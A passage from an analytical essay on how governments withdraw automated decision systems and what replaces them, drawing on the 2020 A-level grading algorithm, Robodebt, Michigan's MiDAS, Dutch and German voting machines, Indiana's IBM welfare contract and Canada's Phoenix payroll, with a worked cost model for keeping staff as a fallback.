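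The statement would omit some of what a withdrawal needs. If Arkansas had completed one in 2016, the second entry might have recorded nurses' ability to judge how much care a person needs, and the fourth would have covered where they would still practise it. But no entry covers whether the old method will remain legal, which became the main obstacle two years later, and none covers funding. An institution could complete all five entries, fund none of the practice it had promised, and end up with the kind of documented fallback that Shelby warns about.

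### The cost of keeping people idle

The main objection to the upkeep view is that it gives up the savings automation was bought for, because the staff who could take over are largely those whose salaries the organisation wanted to stop paying. Saving those salaries was the temptation in Shelby's call centre example.

The usual reply is that a fallback is insurance, which can be worth buying even if nobody ever claims on it. An invented example shows when this holds. The office from the backlog arithmetic receives 1,000 cases a day and needs 90 days to rebuild its throughput to 1,100. Suppose it once employed 100 people who each handled 10 cases a day and cost $50,000 a year. After automating, it could keep 20 of them and save $4 million a year, or keep 60 and save $2 million, so the 40 extra people cost $2 million a year.

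If the office then has to withdraw the system, the backlog with 20 people peaks at 72,000 cases and clears 810 days after the switch-off. With 60 people, it peaks at 36,000 and clears after 450 days. Total waiting is the average backlog, which is half the peak, multiplied by the number of days it lasts. That is about 29.2 million case-days with 20 people and 8.1 million with 60. Keeping the extra staff halves the peak but cuts total waiting by 72 percent, because the backlog also clears sooner.

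Let *p* be the chance of a withdrawal in any year and *v* the cost of making one case wait one day. The extra staff are worth keeping if

*p* × 21.1 million × *v* > $2 million.

If a day's wait costs $1, the insurance is worth the money only if *p* is above about 9.5 percent, or roughly one withdrawal every ten years. At $5 a day, one every 50 years is enough. So the insurance may be well worth the money for an office that pays people's rent but not for one that checks old tax returns.

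The example assumes that the 40 people are idle. If they spend half their time on other useful work, keeping them as insurance costs half as much. The example also assumes that each of them can still process 10 cases a day. If they haven't practised, the office may be paying for a fallback that won't work.

The organisation may not buy the insurance even when it is worth buying. The office pays the salaries, while applicants bear most of the harm from waiting. An office that counts only its own costs could put *v* close to zero and cut the staff, so the upkeep view needs someone to make the office pay for them, for instance through laws or compulsory drills. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how companies in US industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking competed by cutting safety because others bore the consequences. They say such competition ends once regulation makes companies bear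 the consequences themselves. The same reasoning supports requiring a fallback, though they don't apply it to that.

Planning to hire people after an automated system is withdrawn is cheaper than keeping staff in post, but it works poorly when many organisations have to withdraw similar systems at the same time, because they would all be looking for the same experienced workers. Staff already in post are most valuable in that situation.

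### Where the three views part

The views differ on what happened to the work when automated systems were withdrawn in the past. If the dependence argument is right, it was done mostly by people and methods that had survived automation. The rebuilding view implies that much of it was taken over by other systems or new staff, or abandoned. On the upkeep view, it also matters whether any surviving fallback had a budget or was simply left over, because a leftover fallback is unlikely to be there next time.

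The rebuilding view predicts that switching off an automated system after the manual fallback has gone will cause an expensive but temporary disruption. The dependence argument predicts that people won't tolerate the disruption and will keep or restore the system. If an unprepared organisation tried to withdraw its system and failed, that would count against the rebuilding view but not against the upkeep view, which predicts the same failure.

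Whether skill returns depends partly on who is learning. A former caseworker who needs a few weeks of practice is better placed than a newcomer with nobody to teach them. Organisations can rely on former staff to rebuild capacity for some years, but eventually newcomers will have to learn without them. Keeping capacity on purpose works only if occasional practice is enough to preserve skill, at a price that organisations or regulators will accept.

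The hardest problem for the upkeep view is how much work a fallback can handle. Shasta County's audit teams could count ballots by hand, but only a small fraction of them. Automation may also let an organisation take on more work than people ever did, in which case restoring the entire old workforce wouldn't be enough. A well-maintained fallback that can handle only the most urgent cases may get an organisation through an outage without letting it withdraw the system for good.

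The last disagreement is about whether AI differs from earlier automation. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve the economy gradually, year on year, as earlier technologies did. Their co-authors, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the *AI 2027* side, predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and that arguments about what AI can't do will be irrelevant once the resulting models exist. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits outside the technology, such as law and organisational change, would still apply. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and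 that this is more likely if AI does begin to improve itself in this way.

Fast AI progress would support some parts of the rebuilding view and weaken others. It would probably make a faulty AI system easier to replace with a better one. But it would also leave less time to notice faults before experienced staff had gone, and it could widen the gap between what AI does and what people could take over.

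## What replaced the algorithm in the 2020 A-levels and in Robodebt

England's 2020 A-level grades and Australia's Robodebt are probably the best-known cases of a government withdrawing an algorithm. They give little support to the claim that surviving people and methods filled the gap in past withdrawals, although people often describe both as a return to human judgement, with teachers replacing a grading formula and caseworkers replacing automated debt letters. In England, the regulator fell back on teachers' grades, which schools had produced only about two months earlier to supply the algorithm with data. In Australia, the work of raising debts mostly stopped.

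### Grading students who had sat no exams

Most English university applicants take A-levels at 18, and before 2020 their grades depended mainly on final exams. Jenny Oldroyd told the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (2025), that neither the department nor the exam regulator had a plan for losing a whole exam series. They had planned for a sick student, a flooded school or a leaked paper. Roger Taylor, who chaired the regulator, told MPs that its first advice was to hold the exams with social distancing, its second was to delay them, and its third was to calculate grades without exams (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). The government cancelled the exams on 18 March, and Oldroyd writes that the department has found no document showing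 exactly how that decision was made.

An earlier exam reform had, as a side effect, left little else to fall back on before anyone designed an algorithm. From 2015, the government replaced A-level modules, which students took throughout the course, with exams at the end. Tes' *Cambridge Assessment research finds that half of teachers’ grade predictions are wrong* (2015) reported that fewer schools would probably offer AS-levels, which many students took halfway through, because the results would no longer count towards the A-level. Many students therefore reached March 2020 with few official marks in their subjects.

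The regulator, Ofqual, then designed a procedure for schools and exam boards to follow:

1. For each student in each subject, the school submitted a centre assessment grade, the grade it judged the student would have achieved had the exams taken place. Teachers could use mock exams, coursework and other evidence, and the head had to sign a declaration.
2. The school also ranked its students in each subject from strongest to weakest.
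3. The exam board worked out how the school's past students had done in that subject.
4. It adjusted this distribution if the current students had done better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16.
5. It gave out grades down the school's ranking until they matched the adjusted distribution. In practice it did this by turning ranks into marks and applying national grade boundaries.

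Suppose a school has 20 students in a subject, and its past students got 10 percent A\*, 20 percent A, 30 percent B, 30 percent C and 10 percent D. If the new students have similar GCSE results, the two highest-ranked get an A\*, the next four an A, the next six a B, the next six a C and the last two a D, even if their teacher judged that nobody in the class would get less than a C. Barnaby Lenon, who chaired the Independent Schools Council, told Tes that the calculation combined past results with the rankings and did not use the grades teachers had submitted.

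In the 2020 A-levels, students in classes of size 5 or below got their school's grades, those in classes between 5 and 15 got a blend of the school's and the model's grades, and those in classes above 15 got the model's grades. The exam boards measured class size with a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if any of the numbers in it is low, so a school with no past results in a subject counted as size zero. The lower threshold had a statistical basis. Mike Cresswell, who chaired the regulator's expert advisers, showed that with five or fewer students nobody could be 95 percent confident that a school had been generous rather than had a good year.

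The exception for small classes made the model look biased towards private schools, where such classes are more common. The Sixth Form Colleges Association cited an exam board analysis in which the model alone had determined the grades for 78 percent of entries at its members' colleges, compared with 28 percent at independent schools. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that the model had nevertheless given private schools less of an overall advantage than schools' own grades would have.

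### Why the model lowered so many grades

Of the A-level grades students received on 13 August, 58.7 percent matched those their schools had submitted, about 39 percent were lower and about 2 percent were higher. Most changes were of one grade, but 25,175 results, or 3.5 percent, were at least two grades lower, according to Ofqual.

The schools' grades were far better than the results in any normal year. The government had directed the regulator to keep the distribution similar to previous years, but accepting all the schools' grades would have made the share of entries graded A or above about 12 percentage points too high. Nearly two grades in five were lowered because there was an excess at several grade boundaries, and each involved different students. Removing the surplus at A moves some students down to B, while removing the surplus at B moves others down to C. With a surplus of 10 to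 12 points at each of A, B and C, about 30 grades in every 100 have to be lowered to correct those three boundaries alone.

Even honest teachers could produce this excess. Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 percent chance of an A. They can all reasonably consider themselves A-grade students, and a teacher asked for each one's most likely grade would write down an A. In a normal year, though, about 200 of them would do badly on the day and get a B. A model that keeps results in line with a normal year has to give about 200 of them a B too, with no exam to show which ones. Each of those students would probably have got an A in the exam. Taylor concluded that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept this.

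The regulator knew that the model would give some students the wrong grade. When it tested the chosen method on 2019 data, more than 90 percent of predictions in most A-level subjects were within one grade of the real result. That standard is loose, because a prediction of B counts as within one grade even for a student who would have earned the A they needed to get into university.

Oldroyd quotes an official analysis from July that found no consistency in how generously schools had graded, so the boards could not have corrected for the generosity by lowering everyone's grades by a similar amount. Some schools whose students had previously received everything from A\* to E submitted nothing below an A. The regulator told heads that it expected adjustments because schools had had no chance to develop a common approach. It therefore knew, weeks before it needed a fallback, that the only one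 available was poor.

### From results day to the reversal

Scotland, which had also adjusted the grades teachers had given, announced on 11 August that it would award the original grades. That evening the English government announced that students could instead appeal if they had done better in a valid mock exam. The regulator would have to decide what "valid" meant.

Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that few students had sat every paper under exam conditions and had it properly marked, and that most had only partial evidence from tests taken at different times. Schools had already considered that evidence when they chose their grades, and a head who now claimed a higher grade because of a mock would be contradicting a declaration they had signed. The regulator's board agreed to allow appeals based on mocks on condition that no student could get a higher grade than the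 school's original one. It published the rules on Saturday 15 August. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, objected that evening, and the regulator took them down.

Two exam boards also worried that they couldn't handle large numbers of individual appeals against the model's grades, and students needed answers by early September to keep their university places. Taylor thought that appeals based on mock results would have left 85 or 90 percent of candidates with the school's grade, while a small number missed out because they had no mock to use. GCSE results were due on 20 August, which left no time to revise the model. By the regulator's count, it had put 237,528 GCSE results at least two grades below the school's.

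After three emergency meetings, the board had decided by the end of Sunday 16 August to give each student the higher of the school's grade and the model's. Taylor announced this on Monday afternoon, four days after the A-level results. The exam boards reissued A-level grades that week and released GCSEs on time. Withdrawing the model completely was easier than repairing it because the exam boards already held a replacement grade for almost every student.

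The regulator's officials did not think the replacement was more accurate. On the Sunday, Cath Jadhav, its director of standards, wrote that using the schools' grades would probably cause more unfairness but was the quickest alternative and might preserve some trust. When exam boards had raised the possibility of accepting schools' grades for every A-level subject in July, the regulator had argued that this would undermine public confidence. It adopted the policy in August because it thought this had become necessary to maintain public confidence.

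The 2020 A-level case is better evidence that a fallback makes withdrawal quick than that it makes officials willing to withdraw a system. The regulator, Ofqual, had the schools' grades throughout July and still chose the model. It changed its mind because of protests, Scotland's decision to return to teachers' estimates, and the collapse of the plan to allow appeals based on mock exam results. It could then withdraw the model's grades within days because it already had the schools' grades.

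After the withdrawal, students still kept any A-level grade that the model had set higher than their school had. This applied to about 2 percent of grades.

### A fallback made by the algorithm

Exams, the older method, did not return that August. The government had promised an autumn exam series for students who were unhappy with their grades, and many officials had expected this to limit the damage. Taylor said that by July the series was no longer a reasonable alternative, because schools had not reopened and universities had made no arrangements for late entry. For some private candidates, such as students taught at home, the series was the only way to get a grade, since no school knew their work well enough to judge it.

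When the exams were cancelled, exam boards did not have teachers' estimates on file for every student. In March, Jadhav warned that the regulator would have to start collecting them immediately, and officials expected this to be a lot of work for teachers. By 17 June the boards had received about 96 percent of the estimates. Schools produced these grades as an input to the model, and if neither the model nor some similar plan had required them, there would have been nothing to revert to in August.

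For large classes, the model used teachers' rankings of students but not the grades teachers had submitted. Michelle Meadows, the regulator's director of research, explained to an adviser in June that having the grades as well allowed special treatment of small schools and small subjects. If the regulator had found another way to deal with small classes, it might have collected only rankings. The exam boards could not have used those to replace the model's grades, because a ranking shows that one student is better than another but not whether either deserves an A.

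The failed attempt to use mock exam results shows how much it mattered that the exam boards had already collected the centre assessment grades. Mock results were also human judgements, and most were older than the centre assessment grades, but schools held them in different forms and some students had none. The centre assessment grades weren't much better evidence of ability, since schools had partly based them on the mocks. They were usable because the boards held them for nearly every student, in the same format and with a headteacher's signature.

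In the 2020 A-levels, teachers' judgements that had been fed into the algorithm replaced its results, which is one of the four ways a withdrawal can end. The case gives only limited support to the idea that surviving capacity filled the gap. Teachers still knew their students and could judge their work, a task no software had taken over. But the model had been used for only one set of results, so nobody had had time to forget anything, and the case can't show what happens after years of delegation.

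The A-level fallback would also be hard to copy in a system that decides new cases every day. A-level grades are issued in one annual batch, so once the boards had a stored judgement for each student, there was no backlog. An agency that switched off its eligibility software would have no human judgements on new applicants, even if it held some on past ones. England faced a mild version of this problem in 2021, when the government cancelled exams again and teachers had to grade a new set of students from scratch, this time with no model to adjust the results.

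### What the higher grades cost

In 2019, 25.2 percent of A-level entries in England received an A or above. Under the 2020 model the figure was 27.6 percent, because the regulator had resolved many technical choices in students' favour. After the reversal it was about 38 percent, 12.9 points higher than in 2019. The share receiving a B or above rose by 14.3 points from 2019.

Universities had made offers on the assumption that some applicants would miss their grades. After the reversal, many more had met them, including some whose places had already gone to someone else. The government dropped that year's cap on each university's student recruitment on the day of the reversal, and a few days later it relaxed the separate limits on medicine and dentistry. Universities took extra students where they had room and asked others to wait a year. The British Medical Association welcomed the reversal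 but warned that oversubscribed medical courses would be worse for students and would overload staff.

The fallback was quick for the exam boards partly because universities did much of the remaining work. It also affected students in other years, who had to compete with people holding more generous grades. David Simmonds, an MP on the House of Commons Education Committee, said in September 2020 that he was receiving many more complaints about the consequences of the reversal than about the original results. Exams returned in 2022, but the regulator took until 2023 to bring grades back towards their old level, in two stages.

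The exam system survived this interruption well. It still had exam boards, past papers, mark schemes and a large pool of teachers who could work as examiners. This is some evidence that an organisation can resume a large manual task after two years without it. However, the boards ran a smaller exam series in autumn 2020 and had always intended to restart, so the interruption was more like a long outage than a permanent handover.

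### What Robodebt's staff did before and after automation

The manual process that preceded Robodebt was small but fairly careful. Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. It found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff reviewed the 20,000 or so most likely to involve a large overpayment. They treated a discrepancy only as a reason to look further. An officer would ask the person to explain it and, if necessary, use the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer.

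The new scheme started in 2015. In its first phase, staff still handled the cases, but they no longer routinely asked employers for records. If the person didn't supply better evidence, an officer used income averaging, which spreads annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. In 2016 the department moved the process online and automated most of it. People now had to confirm or correct their income through a website, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. If they didn't respond, the system averaged the annual figure and calculated a debt. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of reviews its staff had previously done in a year.

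Averaging annual income across fortnights could make it look as if people had underreported their earnings. For example, a person might be unemployed and on benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then find a job and earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and failed to report it, when they had earned nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only if income was steady, which is often not true of people who move on and off benefits. Australian law based entitlement on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, so an average didn't prove that a debt existed.

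Staff had averaged income by hand before 2015, though in more limited circumstances. Defenders of Robodebt later pointed to this history, but it doesn't justify the scheme. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, condemned the scheme as unfair and unlawful. The legal fault was in the averaging rule, and automation made it far more harmful by applying the rule to hundreds of thousands of people. Simply giving the work back to staff would have left the fault in place, because an officer who applies the rule by hand gets the same wrong debt as the computer.

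### What happened when averaging stopped

In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that income averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. On 19 November the department told staff that it would no longer raise debts on that basis and would require further proof of what someone had earned. It froze recovery of existing debts that depended on averaging while it reviewed them. On 27 November, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared by consent that her debt was not valid.

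In principle, the new rule restored something like the old manual review. Staff could still raise a debt if they obtained payslips, bank statements or an employer's records. But the old process had handled about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated one had started that many in a week, so manual review at its former scale could have replaced only about 2 percent of the volume. In early 2020 the pandemic led the government to pause much of its debt recovery and gave benefits staff many new claims to process. The mass reviews ended, and staff did not take over nearly as many.

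In May 2020 the government announced that it would repay about A$721 million collected on 470,000 debts. Reviewing each debt again to establish what the person really owed would have taken staff more than 23 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. The government avoided this by cancelling every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging and refunding whatever people had paid. Staff still had to find the affected debts, trace people and answer their questions, but they did not have to reconstruct anyone's fortnightly earnings.

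This made the withdrawal much easier but less accurate, since some of the people whose debts were cancelled had probably been overpaid, and the government gave up trying to work out which ones. In 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action on behalf of those affected. The judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from roughly 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

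When Robodebt ended, the department mainly cut back the task the system had performed. This supports the claim that a manual fallback isn't always necessary, though the department would have needed one if it had switched off the system that paid benefits.

Robodebt offers little support for the idea that lost skills make officials unwilling to withdraw a system. The scheme survived more than three years of public criticism after it went online, and a more obvious reason is that the government had budgeted for large savings from recovered debts. Going back to 20,000 careful reviews a year would have meant giving up most of those savings, even if the department had kept every experienced reviewer.

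## What filled the gap in other withdrawals

Staff did not take back the algorithm's work in either the A-level or the Robodebt case, but two cases can't show whether that is usual. *Automating Public Services* (2022) covers 61 automated systems that governments paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Redden, Brand and colleagues asked researchers and civil society groups for examples in 2020 and searched news reports and official documents for more. They studied 12 of the systems closely and interviewed 23 people. Published cases aren't a random sample, because a system that an agency drops quietly is unlikely to be reported in the news or challenged in court.

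Many of the 61 systems left no gap to fill. Governments banned or suspended 18 before using them and dropped another three during development. Many of the 18 were police uses of facial recognition. Nine more ended after a pilot, when the old method is usually still running. Agencies had put the remaining 31 into use.

Redden and colleagues also counted the factors behind each decision. A system could have several.

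| Factor in the decision to pause or cancel | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
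| Other | 5 |
| A company's decision to stop supplying the system | 3 |

These factors don't include surviving fallback capacity, so the survey neither supports nor refutes the claim that withdrawal depends on it. Anyone coding the reasons for withdrawal would probably miss it, because trained staff make a system easier to drop without giving an agency a reason to drop it. A proper test would compare the fallback staff and manual methods available for withdrawn systems with those available for systems that survived a campaign. It could start with the 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues collected, since 16 of the algorithms were still in use.

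Abandonment usually has six phases, according to Johnson and colleagues. Critics discover an algorithm or the harm it does, diagnose the problem, publicise it and argue with the owner, who then decides whether to repair or abandon the algorithm. The last phase, "death", is the transition away from the algorithm, when a fallback matters. Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Withdrawals forced by courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. An agency in a long legal dispute therefore has time to prepare a fallback, though Arkansas didn't have an approved one when it lost.

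In Idaho, an algorithm had cut some disabled people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers won a settlement that let them keep their original budgets. Earlier budget decisions thus filled the gap, much as teachers' grades did in England, but only for people who already had a budget.

### Michigan's fraud decisions

In Michigan, staff did take back a decision that had been automated. The state's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013, after spending about $44 million on it. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the old system had required a person to review an accusation of fraud, whereas MiDAS could make one without human review. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, and the state could take it out of people's wages and tax refunds. Fraud cases rose from 10,535 in 2012 to 23,385 in 2014, according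 to figures in Bridge Magazine.

The agency had laid off about a third of its staff a year before the launch. Charette lists cutting more than 400 workers among the aims of the new system, but reports from 2012 suggest that automation wasn't the only reason the agency had fewer people to fall back on. According to CBS News' *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices*, the agency cut 432 people and kept about 800, and 177 of those who left were temporary workers from the height of the recession. Officials expected technology to streamline the work, but they blamed the layoffs on federal funding cuts. Caseloads had halved since 2009 (WNMU-FM, *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off*, 2012), and about half the states had reduced federal funding (CNNMoney, *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers*, 2012). It isn't clear how many of the people who left had ever examined a fraud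 case.

Some of the manual fraud work seems to have lapsed before MiDAS arrived. *Employers expect little help from the state in battling phony UI claims*, from the state's small business association (SBAM), describes a judge who ordered a woman to repay almost $3,000 in benefits but threw out penalties of up to $12,000. The agency had sent nobody to the hearing to argue for the penalties.

In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone. Charette attributes the change to federal pressure and a lawsuit. Redden and colleagues credit a 2017 state law with the return to human assessment, but by then humans had been assessing cases for about two years. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) confirms that its own staff were also re-examining the accusations MiDAS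 had already made.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review in August 2017. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the review covered 62,784 cases. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 cases and was refunding more than $20.8 million. People had already been involved in the cases passed to an investigator, so the reversal rate for those cases is a reason not to expect too much from a return to human judgement.

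The review was impressively fast for an office that had lost a third of its staff. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency dealt with 14,454 cases in roughly the first four months of that year, more than all the fraud cases of 2012. But many needed little investigation, so the review took far less time than investigating the same number of new suspicions would have. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had spread a worker's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this, so staff reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

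MiDAS itself kept running, and Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that people were still struggling to get benefits through it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency signed a contract for a replacement in April 2023 (*New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). The agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* reported that the new system's tax functions were live and its benefits functions were due later in 2026. Michigan could make fewer fraud accusations for a while, or make them more slowly, but it couldn't stop paying benefits, so it kept using MiDAS while it waited for a replacement.

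When claims surged in the pandemic, the agency hired temporary workers and brought back former employees and retirees, according to a state audit described by the Michigan Chamber of Commerce. So some people who knew the work were still available years after the layoffs. But the auditors found that the agency had handled the hiring badly, and prosecutors charged one temporary worker with a $3.8 million fraud.

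### Paper ballots in the Netherlands and Germany

About eight of every nine polling stations in the Netherlands used voting machines made by the Dutch company Nedap, according to EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands*. In October 2006, a campaign group showed that someone with brief access to the machines before an election could gain complete and undetected control of the result.

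The Netherlands returned to paper quickly. A government commission recommended it in September 2007, partly because paper makes the outcome easier to check (DutchNews, *Red pencils to return to polling stations*, 2007). At the start of October, The Register (2007) reported that voters in Utrecht would use red pencils in a mayoral vote the following week. Later that month, Parliament withdrew the regulation for approving voting machines, according to *Netherlands*, an account by the National Democratic Institute, which supports elections abroad.

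This seems to conflict with the estimate from Shasta County, where the registrar thought a hand count would need at least 1,255 temporary staff. The main difference is the ballot. A Dutch voter in a parliamentary election marks one candidate on one sheet, so poll workers can sort the sheets into piles and count them. Shasta's ballot in November 2022 had 42 contests. Dutch municipalities also needed people at every polling station, whether or not it had a machine.

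Many Dutch poll workers in 2007 had probably done little or no hand-counting, since voting machines had been common for years and the regulation on approving them dated from 1997. The return to hand-counting therefore depended less on old skills than on the task being simple enough for newcomers to learn quickly. Many people could also count at the same time, because each polling station counted its own ballots.

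The Dutch government considered developing new voting machines but decided against it. According to TrustTheVote's *Dutch Ban E-voting*, this was because the interior ministry said they had "insufficient added value over voting by paper and pencil". This is one of the few cases in which a government openly compared a machine with the manual method and kept the latter because it was good enough. Without a workable paper vote, the machines would have been the better option.

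Even then, the return to manual work was incomplete, because from 2009 Dutch officials used software to add up the results. In February 2017, after the broadcaster RTL concluded that the election would be easy to hack, the authorities decided to stop using the software too, as Shelley (2017) describes in *The Netherlands reverts to counting paper ballots by hand*. The election was on 15 March, so they expected to be able to change the method within weeks.

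Germany had less to replace, because the great majority of its voters had used paper in the 2005 federal election. About two million people had voted on Nedap machines. In March 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using the machines in that election had been unconstitutional, because ordinary citizens couldn't check the essential steps of the count without specialist knowledge. The court let the 2005 result stand, and the whole country voted on paper in September 2009. Districts that gave up their machines could copy the paper voting that most other districts had always used.

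### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana's welfare system is the hardest of these cases, because people needed decisions on food stamps or medical cover every day. In 2006, the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise and run much of the application process. About 1,500 state employees moved to a private contractor. Call centres, online forms and scanned documents replaced caseworkers assigned to particular families. Redden and colleagues report that thousands of people were refused benefits, and that the contract tied the state to a system that didn't work as promised.

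The governor cancelled the contract in October 2009. The state then introduced what it called a hybrid system, which brought back more face-to-face help in local offices but kept much of the technology. It also took over IBM's subcontracts, so many of the same people kept handling cases.

Indiana had to pay for this continuity: in 2016, its Supreme Court upheld a $40 million award to IBM for the subcontracts the state had taken over, although it also found that IBM had seriously breached the main contract. A judge later ordered IBM to pay the state $128 million in damages, before deducting what the state owed IBM. Indiana had moved much of its welfare workforce off the public payroll, but it could still get many of those workers back by taking over a contract. An agency whose supplier had replaced the workers with software would not have had that option.

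### Tools that flagged people and places

Some systems never took over the work from staff. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records from different agencies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It was separate from the tax authority's algorithm for finding childcare benefit fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI only produced leads for investigators to follow up, so without it they lost a source of leads but could still investigate.

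In 2020, Los Angeles police withdrew PredPol, which predicted where crimes were likely to happen. A year earlier they had suspended LASER, which identified people and places for police attention. The department's inspector general had found several problems with the two programmes, and a local coalition had campaigned against them for years. Officers had kept patrolling the city while the programmes were in use, so they did not have to relearn how to do it.

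But software may have come back in another form. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2021 Guardian report that a new effort by the Los Angeles police shared many of the old programmes' flaws. PredPol's maker changed its name to Geolitica a month after losing the department's business and continued to sell to other cities. In 2023 another company, SoundThinking, acquired some of its technology and kept versions of it in use.

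| Withdrawal | Staff before and during automation | What did the work afterwards | Known costs and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS fraud decisions, Michigan, 2015 | About 1,200 agency staff before the 2012 layoffs and 800 after | Trained staff decided fraud cases, while MiDAS still handled claims | Two years to re-examine old cases; over $20.8 million in refunds |
| Voting machines, Netherlands, 2007 | Poll workers throughout, using machines almost everywhere by 2006 | Poll workers with paper ballots, and software for adding up results from 2009 | Paper voting within weeks; government later rejected new machines |
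| Voting machines, Germany, 2009 | Poll workers throughout, mostly using paper | Poll workers with paper ballots | Paper voting nationwide at the next federal election |
| IBM welfare contract, Indiana, 2009 | About 1,500 state employees moved to a contractor | Contractors under state control, more local help and much of the old technology | $40 million for subcontracts; years of litigation; damages from IBM |
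| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | Investigators throughout | Investigators without SyRI's leads | Investigation could continue |
| PredPol, Los Angeles, 2020 | Patrol officers throughout | The same officers, and later a new data-based effort | Patrols continued; the maker sold to other cities |

### When withdrawal was easy

SyRI and PredPol were easy to do without because they advised people who still did the work. MiDAS made fraud decisions and Robodebt raised debts, and governments could cut back both tasks for a while because much of the work could wait. Withdrawals like these are weak evidence that people can take back work they have fully delegated.

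The Dutch voting machines are an exception to this pattern. They recorded and counted the votes themselves, and an election can't be skipped, yet the country gave them up within weeks. This is a problem for the argument that rebuilding manual capacity takes too long, at least for tasks that are easy to teach and to divide among many people. It is less of a problem for tasks such as assessing how much care a disabled person needs, where Arkansas relied on trained nurses who had legal permission to use their judgement.

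The eating disorders association's chatbot is a different kind of exception to the pattern. The association took it down quickly, even though it had already dismissed the helpline's staff. How fast an organisation can switch off a system is therefore a poor measure of how well it can manage without it.

None of these cases involved an organisation that had lost its trained people and then took back complicated work that had to continue every day. Indiana came closest, but it kept many of the workers and much of the technology.

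## The Canadian Phoenix payroll, where the fallback was removed first

Canada's federal government cut many of its trained payroll staff before it had a working system to replace them. Its new payroll software, Phoenix, began paying people wrongly in 2016, and ten years later the government was still using it. Phoenix is a harder case than the systems withdrawn in Michigan, Indiana or the Netherlands, because many of the trained staff had gone and employees still had to be paid.

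### Cutting the staff before the software worked

The government's payroll software, the Regional Pay System, was 40 years old when the government decided to replace it in 2009. It depended on pay advisers, specialists who processed pay, advised employees and corrected errors. Their work was complicated because there were more than 80,000 pay rules for about 290,000 employees, according to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *The Pay Problem* (2018).

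The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes a plan to move pay services for 46 departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and to switch all 101 departments and agencies to Phoenix, which IBM was adapting from commercial software. The government would cut about 1,200 pay adviser positions and create 550 positions at the new centre, 460 of them for advisers. The other 55 departments and agencies kept about 800 advisers of their own. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year.

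Most of the savings depended on each adviser doing more work. Before centralisation, advisers each handled 184 employees' files on average. The department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, expected 200 after centralisation and at least 400 with Phoenix. In July 2015, the Miramichi advisers were still using the old software and could manage only about 150 each. Many experienced advisers had refused to move there, so many of the staff were new to the job.

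At that rate, the 460 advisers could handle 69,000 files. The department had already given them 92,000 and planned to send another 92,000 when Phoenix started. Handling all 184,000 would have taken about 1,230 advisers, slightly more than the number of positions the government was eliminating. Manual throughput had therefore fallen before Phoenix processed anyone's pay. By 31 January 2016 the centre had 95,589 requests outstanding, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

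The software would also do less than the plan assumed. In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The project's executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. They also shortened the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. The advisers would have to do the work that Phoenix couldn't, but the project's managers didn't increase the planned number of advisers to match.

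In June 2015 the executives cancelled a pilot that would have tested Phoenix in one department under real conditions while the old system kept paying people. They cancelled it because the software had major defects, and they didn't reschedule it because that would have delayed the launch.

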